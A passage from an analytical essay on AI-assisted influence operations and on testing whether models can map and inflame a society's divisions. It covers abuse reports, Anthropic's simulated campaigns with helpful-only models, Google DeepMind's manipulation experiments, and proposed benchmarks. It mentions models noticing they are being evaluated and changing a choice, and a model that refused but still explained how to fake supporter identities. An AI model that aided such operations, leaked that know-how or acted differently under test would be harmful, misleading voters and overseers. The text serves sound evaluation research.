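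The table also shows that a high rating doesn't require a well-chosen division. One operation in OpenAI's February report defended an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina, a subject that divided few Argentines. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, yet the operation was rated at the low end of Category Four because some regional news sites published its articles.

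No case shows a model revealing a division to an operator, but this is limited evidence that it hasn't happened, because it could have happened without anyone outside the operation noticing. An investigator would need to find a conversation in which the model named a division the operator hadn't mentioned, and then connect it to a campaign. Asking what people in Bolivia argue about wouldn't attract attention by itself, since a student or a tourist might ask the same thing. The companies also publish only some of what they find.

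### Cases that nobody has caught

These reports cover only operations that somebody caught, and careless operators are easier to catch than careful ones. Companies also banned some of the operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach partly reflects the bans. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, and are not typical of misuse.

Models that operators run on their own computers are a larger blind spot. The Chinese user's reports mentioned locally run versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can see what people do with those. An operator could study a society with a local model and use ChatGPT only to polish the results, so OpenAI would not see the analysis being done. Also, none of the influence cases in Anthropic's September report involved the company's strongest class of models.

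The companies are also reporting on their own products, so they have reason to show that they catch abuse, and perhaps to describe the threat as serious but under control. In the data centre case, OpenAI had a more direct interest, because it needs data centres and the campaign criticised them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reported that independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. OpenAI did acknowledge that the public concerns were real and that the campaign had not visibly shifted opinion.

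Outsiders have confirmed parts of other cases. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about the operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, that listed prominent scholars as its experts. At least three of them had connections to the Council on Foreign Relations, whose *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* confirms that none of these scholars had heard of the institute. Such checks can show that an operation existed and was deceptive, but not what its audience came to believe.

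Renée DiResta argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns affect public opinion. She also led one of the studies of the Internet Research Agency that the Senate committee commissioned, so she has followed such operations since before they involved language models.

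The evidence that AI increases the quantity of content is strong. One man in Bangladesh produced hundreds of false stories, and a single advertising agency published in about 20 languages. Quality is harder to judge. Models clearly help people write in languages they don't speak well, but more fluent posts haven't reliably attracted readers. DiResta's caution about effects on public opinion seems right, because none of the companies' reports compares the opinions of people who saw a campaign with those of people who didn't, as Eady and colleagues did for Twitter in 2016. Counts of views and shares can't replace that comparison. The Internet Research Agency got far more views and shares than nearly all of these operations, and researchers still struggled to find an effect.

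## Testing models for the ability to map and exploit divisions

A developer can learn what a new model could do for an operator by giving it the operator's job in a simulation. Studying real operations after they are caught is slower and covers only models already in use. Anthropic has published results from such simulations since April 2026, and one of its simulated campaigns seems to be the most direct test so far of whether a model can find a society's divisions and inflame them.

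### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the first version of the test. The model operates accounts on simulated social media platforms, where moderators and opponents obstruct it. In one scenario, a user tells it to use accounts that pose as ordinary citizens to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, the user tells it to identify demographic fault lines and inflame them with emotional messages adapted to each group's culture.

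Anthropic wanted to measure ability and not willingness, so it used helpful-only models, which are versions with reduced training to refuse harmful requests. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the score is the average share that a model met:

| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |

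The fully trained versions scored near 0 per cent because they generally refused from the start. Anthropic concluded that even the helpful-only Mythos Preview would need a person to direct most steps and couldn't effectively manage a network of fake accounts by itself. Outside evaluators got results consistent with Anthropic's.

Anthropic later revised the test. A campaign now runs for several simulated weeks, during which the platforms may ban accounts or limit how often they post. Each model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three sizes, and Anthropic publishes the median score for the largest size, out of 32 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives these results:

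| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 placed that model between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic compares the scores with two tiers of risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 requires it to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with systematic targeting and less than 10 per cent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

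Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model came close to the highest possible score, so the test could no longer separate models near the threshold. The targets were also users simulated by Claude, and only experiments with people can show whether a person comes to trust a model or keeps a new belief.

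Both reasons are sound. However, Anthropic knew before running the test that the targets were simulated, and would have had the same reason to doubt a high score from any model. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the company's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saying that it should specify what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Scores below the threshold are also hard to interpret. Anthropic had judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation, yet it scored only 2.5 points less than Mythos 5.1 on inflaming divisions.

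A harder version of the test still wouldn't show how well a model maps divisions, because the published score is a single total. Suppose 4 of the 32 points are for choosing the right divisions and the other 28 are for setting up accounts, posting and recovering from bans. A model that chose entirely the wrong divisions could score 28, about as much as Mythos 5.1, while a model that mapped them perfectly might score 4 because it kept losing its accounts. The system cards don't report these abilities separately, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether newer models have become better at finding divisions or only at running accounts.

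Comparing the scenarios doesn't help much either in judging how well models find divisions, because the scenarios have different criteria and one set may be easier to meet. In April, every model did worse at inflaming divisions than at discouraging voters, which might suggest that finding the divisions was the hard part. In the revised test, however, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did better at inflaming divisions.

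The simulated users could also make a poor map look good. If they are stereotypes, as simulated partisans tend to be, a campaign based on an equally stereotyped map would work well on them but might fail in a country where many people have mixed views.

### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on real people instead. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

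They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Persuading someone with relevant facts and sound reasons doesn't count. They then measure propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and behaviour change compared with those of a control group.

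Each experiment went through the same steps:

1. Participants rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100.
2. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal, which was to argue for one side. For one group, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it only the goal, and told it not to deceive people or make things up.
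3. The control group read information cards, which also favoured one side.
4. Everyone rated their belief again. They then had the chance to commit to an action in principle, and to commit money.
5. The researchers explained the experiment in a video and text, and participants had to pass a quiz on the explanation.

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to a slanted selection of facts. The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. Results varied between subjects and between countries, so a model that does little harm in one country may do more in another. This is a problem for the field because most of its experiments take place in Britain and the United States.

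Using manipulative tactics more often was not consistently associated with changing more minds. One likely reason is that the efficacy measure counts every change of belief, including those produced by good arguments. In the large British study of chatbots described earlier, models persuaded people mainly with factual claims, which a model can make without manipulation. Counting tactics also gives a clumsy attempt to frighten someone the same weight as a subtle one, even though the clumsy one may put people off. Models may also use more tactics when people resist. The most manipulative conversations would then include many with the most stubborn people, which would make the tactics look less effective than they are.

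A developer can't use the number of manipulative sentences in a model's transcripts to estimate how much the model changes people's minds, even though counting them is much cheaper than recruiting ten thousand people.

A test of manipulation can also miss messages that exploit a political division without manipulating anyone. In the invented country, B could win over some of A's supporters by telling them, truthfully, that A's leaders oppose the water plan. By Akbulut and colleagues' definition, this is rational persuasion, so a model that wrote the message would get a low propensity score even though the message could split A. The average change in belief could hide the split too, so researchers would have to report the effect on each group separately.

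### Company frameworks and EU rules

Developers disagree about whether they should test models for manipulation before release. In September 2025, Google added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the abilities that call for extra safeguards. A model meets the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The manipulation results Google published for Gemini 3 Pro are based on the methods in Akbulut and colleagues' study.

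OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion, one of the original risk categories, from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had rated GPT-4o as a medium risk in that category in 2024. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. Those investigations produced much of the evidence in the previous section, but they begin only after a model is in use.

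The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code, so OpenAI has to assess manipulation under it even though its own framework leaves that risk out. Anthropic's two tiers come from a document it wrote to meet the code and a Californian law.

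The AI Act itself is narrower. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Their own study had to use a lower standard because significantly harming participants to measure that harm would be unethical.

None of these documents sets a threshold for how well a model knows a society's divisions. The references to targeting in Anthropic's second tier and in the EU code come closest, but a model could accurately list a country's wedge issues without persuading, deceiving or targeting anybody. Leaving out a threshold may be reasonable, since such knowledge has added little to persuasion in experiments, but it means that no developer has to measure what its models know about these divisions.

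### Comparing a map with the country

To test mapping alone, researchers would ask a model about a country's divisions and compare its answers with a survey of the country's residents. The survey should be representative and large enough to report each party's supporters separately. Even with 500 supporters of A, its estimate of the share who want the water plan could easily be off by 4 points in either direction. If two issues differ by less than that, researchers can't tell from the survey which divides A more, and they shouldn't penalise a model for getting them the wrong way round. They can estimate how well any method could do by splitting the respondents at random and comparing the halves, as Benoit and colleagues did with experts on party positions.

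People may not tell an interviewer what they think about a dangerous subject, so researchers sometimes use a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The president should resign." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, then about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. The estimate is much less precise than one from a direct question, so the method needs more respondents.

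In the United States, a model can do well by guessing that people follow their party. A better test would include countries with several parties, countries divided mainly by language or region, and countries about which little is written in English. A foreign operator would also gain the most from a model's help in those countries.

A model may answer survey questions from memory even when the survey is newer than its training text. The training text of Mythos 5.1 ends in June 2026, but the main divisions in most countries change slowly, so a model that had memorized a 2024 survey could answer many questions from a July 2026 survey correctly. The test therefore needs some questions that no pollster has asked before. The testers should also record the model's answers before the survey results exist, and keep the model away from live web searches that might turn up the results later.

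To check whether a model is using the documents it is given or relying on memory, the testers could run it twice, once with no documents and once with a fixed collection of local posts, speeches and news reports. If the second map is much better, the model got information from the documents. A stricter test is to edit the documents so that two parties exchange positions on an issue. A model that is using the documents will report the new positions instead of the ones it remembers.

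Using an invented country avoids the memory problem completely, because the designers choose its divisions. It also puts no real society at risk. The designers could decide that 55 per cent of A's supporters want the water plan, generate thousands of posts from people with those opinions, and test whether a model can recover the figure. But if a language model writes the posts, the invented citizens may express their views more clearly and predictably than real people do, and a high score would show only that a model can interpret another model's writing.

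A model may also realise that an invented country is a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in a way that affected one of its choices. For Mythos 5.1 the figure was 35 per cent. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The audit looks for misbehaviour, not political knowledge, so the share might be quite different in a mapping test. Still, a request to analyse real documents from a real country looks like ordinary research, so a model has less reason to suspect a test.

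### Separate scores

Structure, wedge issues and grievances are separate things to map, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. A single score for mapping would hide these differences, as the total score does in Anthropic's test.

For structure, the testers can compare the model's correlations between issues with those in the survey. The order and the size of the correlations need separate scores, as this example with four pairs of issues shows:

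| Pair of issues | Survey | Model | Same guess for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and calendar | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Taxes and water | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Schools and religion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Taxes and pensions | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average error | | 0.275 | 0.15 |

The model ranks the four pairs correctly, which is enough for someone who only wants to know which issues go together. But it exaggerates the strength of every link, so its average error is nearly twice what it would be if it had guessed 0.3 for every pair. Current models often make this kind of mistake, so a test that reported only rank correlations would make them look more accurate than they are.

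A score for wedge issues should measure how much more divided a party is than its rival, counting only people who care about the issue. One possibility is the share of a party's supporters who disagree with their leaders on the issue and call it very important, minus the same share for the rival. In the invented country, 55 per cent of A's supporters disagree with their leaders about water, and a fifth of those call it very important, which makes 11 per cent of A's supporters. Only 5 per cent of B's supporters disagree with their leaders, and a fifth of those call the issue very important, which makes 1 per cent. The water plan therefore scores 10 points as a wedge against A. An issue would score zero if both parties had the same share of committed dissenters, even if the argument over it were fierce.

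Testers should ask the model to name wedge issues before they show it a list, because identifying the issue is much of the task. The experiment that had GPT-3 predict the American division over COVID-19 gave the model the issue, so it didn't test this step. The model can then rate a fixed list that includes many issues that are not wedges, which would show how often it mistakes them for wedges.

Testers can check a model's answers about grievances against a survey of the groups concerned. This test is most informative where public text is misleading. Suppose a new regional flag bothers 5 per cent of uplanders and 8 per cent of posts in the uplands complain about it, while closed clinics anger 40 per cent of uplanders but only 0.5 per cent of posts mention them. A model that only counts posts will report the flag as the main grievance, but one that also uses information about life in the uplands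 might not.

### Simple baselines and human experts

A score means little until we know how easily someone could get it without a model. Take five issues in the invented country, and number them from 1, the most divisive according to a survey, to 5, the least. Spearman's rank correlation compares another ranking with this one:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of issues and d is the difference between an issue's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The testers also try a ranking that somebody has copied from a survey of a neighbouring country:

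| Survey rank | Model's rank | d² | Copied rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | | 2 |

With five issues, n(n² − 1) is 120. The model scores 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which is high but below the copied ranking's score of 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The copied ranking also identifies the most divisive issue correctly, which the model fails to do, so an operator with money for only one campaign would have done better with the foreign survey.

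This doesn't prove that the model knows nothing about the country. The country may be so much like its neighbour that special knowledge had little to add. The testers could learn more from a country that differs from its neighbours. If the copied ranking there were 4, 2, 1, 5, 3, its ρ would be only 0.1, and a model that still scored 0.8 must have got its information from somewhere else.

Five issues are also too few to rule out luck. There are 120 ways to order them, and 8 of those give a ρ of at least 0.8, so one random guess in 15 would score at least as well as the model. For random orders, the standard deviation of ρ is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 with five issues and about 0.14 with fifty. A test with fifty issues in each of several countries would make a high score by luck very unlikely.

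Other baselines are worth including because each could offer another explanation for a good result. Comparing the results with the last published survey, which the model may have read about, shows how much has changed since then. A word count of the same documents shows whether the task needed a language model. Guessing that every issue follows party lines is hard to beat in some countries but useless in others.

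The human comparison should include people an operator might hire, such as local journalists, party workers and academics who study the country. They should get the same questions and documents as the model, and enough time to do the work well. Because experts disagree, testers should recruit several and report scores for both the typical expert and the average of the experts' answers, which will often be more accurate than most of the individual experts. A model that beat the typical expert but not the average could replace one consultant but not a good panel. It would also be useful to test ordinary citizens, since people are often wrong about what their political opponents think and the model may have learned the same mistakes from them.

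### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more someone can do with an AI system than without it. A model may map a country's divisions well and still provide no uplift, because its user could have found the same answers in a newspaper. To measure uplift, researchers could recruit people who know nothing about a country and give them two days to map its divisions. Everyone would have a search engine and published surveys, and a random half would also have the model. Suppose local experts score 0.75 on the test. If the newcomers score 0.5 without the model and 0.7 with it, the model has closed most of the gap with the experts. If they score 0.68 without it, the model has added little to what they could find by searching. The study should include cheap models and models that anyone can download, as well as the strongest ones, since real operators have used both kinds.

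The newcomers' maps would still not show that a better map makes a campaign more effective. To test this, researchers would have to give some campaign designers an accurate map, some a stereotyped one and some none, then compare how well their campaigns worked on real people. Since trying to make a society more hostile would be unethical, researchers could ask the designers to reduce hostility between two groups, or to win support for something harmless, and measure the effect on volunteers. The results would be decent evidence about whether maps are useful, though learning what calms people down may not help predict what makes them angry.

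Such experiments could need a very large number of participants. If people's final answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two campaigns. But in the British study, giving chatbots information about a participant added only 0.43 points. Detecting a difference that small would take about 34,000 people in each group. A modest experiment that found no benefit from a map would therefore rule out a big effect but not a small one.

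### Refusals and legitimate requests

Tests of a helpful-only model show what a system can do, but the public gets a version that refuses some requests. Anthropic tests those refusals with 300 election-related prompts that break its rules and 300 that don't. With no extra instructions, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67 per cent of the prompts that broke the rules and refused none of the others. In longer conversations with persistent users, it behaved appropriately about 90 per cent of the time. In one such conversation, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. The model kept declining, but while doing so it described how someone could construct such a list. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations.

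Results like these are weak evidence about mapping, because an operator can ask for the map without mentioning a campaign and write the messages elsewhere. Testers could ask released models the same question about a country's divisions with no stated purpose, then for a university course, a peace negotiation, and a plan to break up a coalition. They should also split a harmful request into harmless parts and check whether the model answers all of them.

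The test should also count refusals of legitimate requests as failures. Otherwise, a model that refused every question about political divisions would score well on safety despite being useless to many people with good reasons to ask. Mediators need to know what each side resents and what it might give up. Researchers use the same information to study why countries fall apart, and a party that wants to keep its supporters united needs to know what might divide them.

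Developers probably can't remove the harmful ability without also removing the useful one. The calculation X uses to find notes that both camps accept also finds the notes that divide them most, and a mediator's list of sore points would be equally useful to a propagandist. Having models refuse to write fake posts or run fake accounts is more practical, because researchers and mediators don't need either.

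### Whether to publish the tests

A mapping test checks whether models can identify a country's best wedge issues. If it covered real countries and had verified answers, it would contain a list of those issues, checked against a survey. Publishing that list could save an operator money, and it would spoil the test, because the answers would end up in the training text of later models. Much of the survey data may already be public, but turning a table of opinions into a shortlist takes some skill, and the published list would already provide the shortlist.

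Keeping everything secret has drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check a score if they don't know what it measures, as with the totals in Anthropic's system cards. Governments and election officials wouldn't learn which countries' divisions a model can map well enough to be a concern. Akbulut and colleagues published their testing protocols and materials so others could use them, which seems right for a method that contains no information about any particular society.

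For mapping, a developer could publish the scoring rules, the baselines, worked examples from an invented country, and separate scores for structure, wedge issues and grievances. It could give the real questions and answers to an independent body, such as a government institute that already tests models, to repeat the test. The most sensitive part is the list of issues that a model found and the local experts missed. People in the country concerned could best use a warning about those issues, and testers could tell them privately before deciding whether to tell anyone else.
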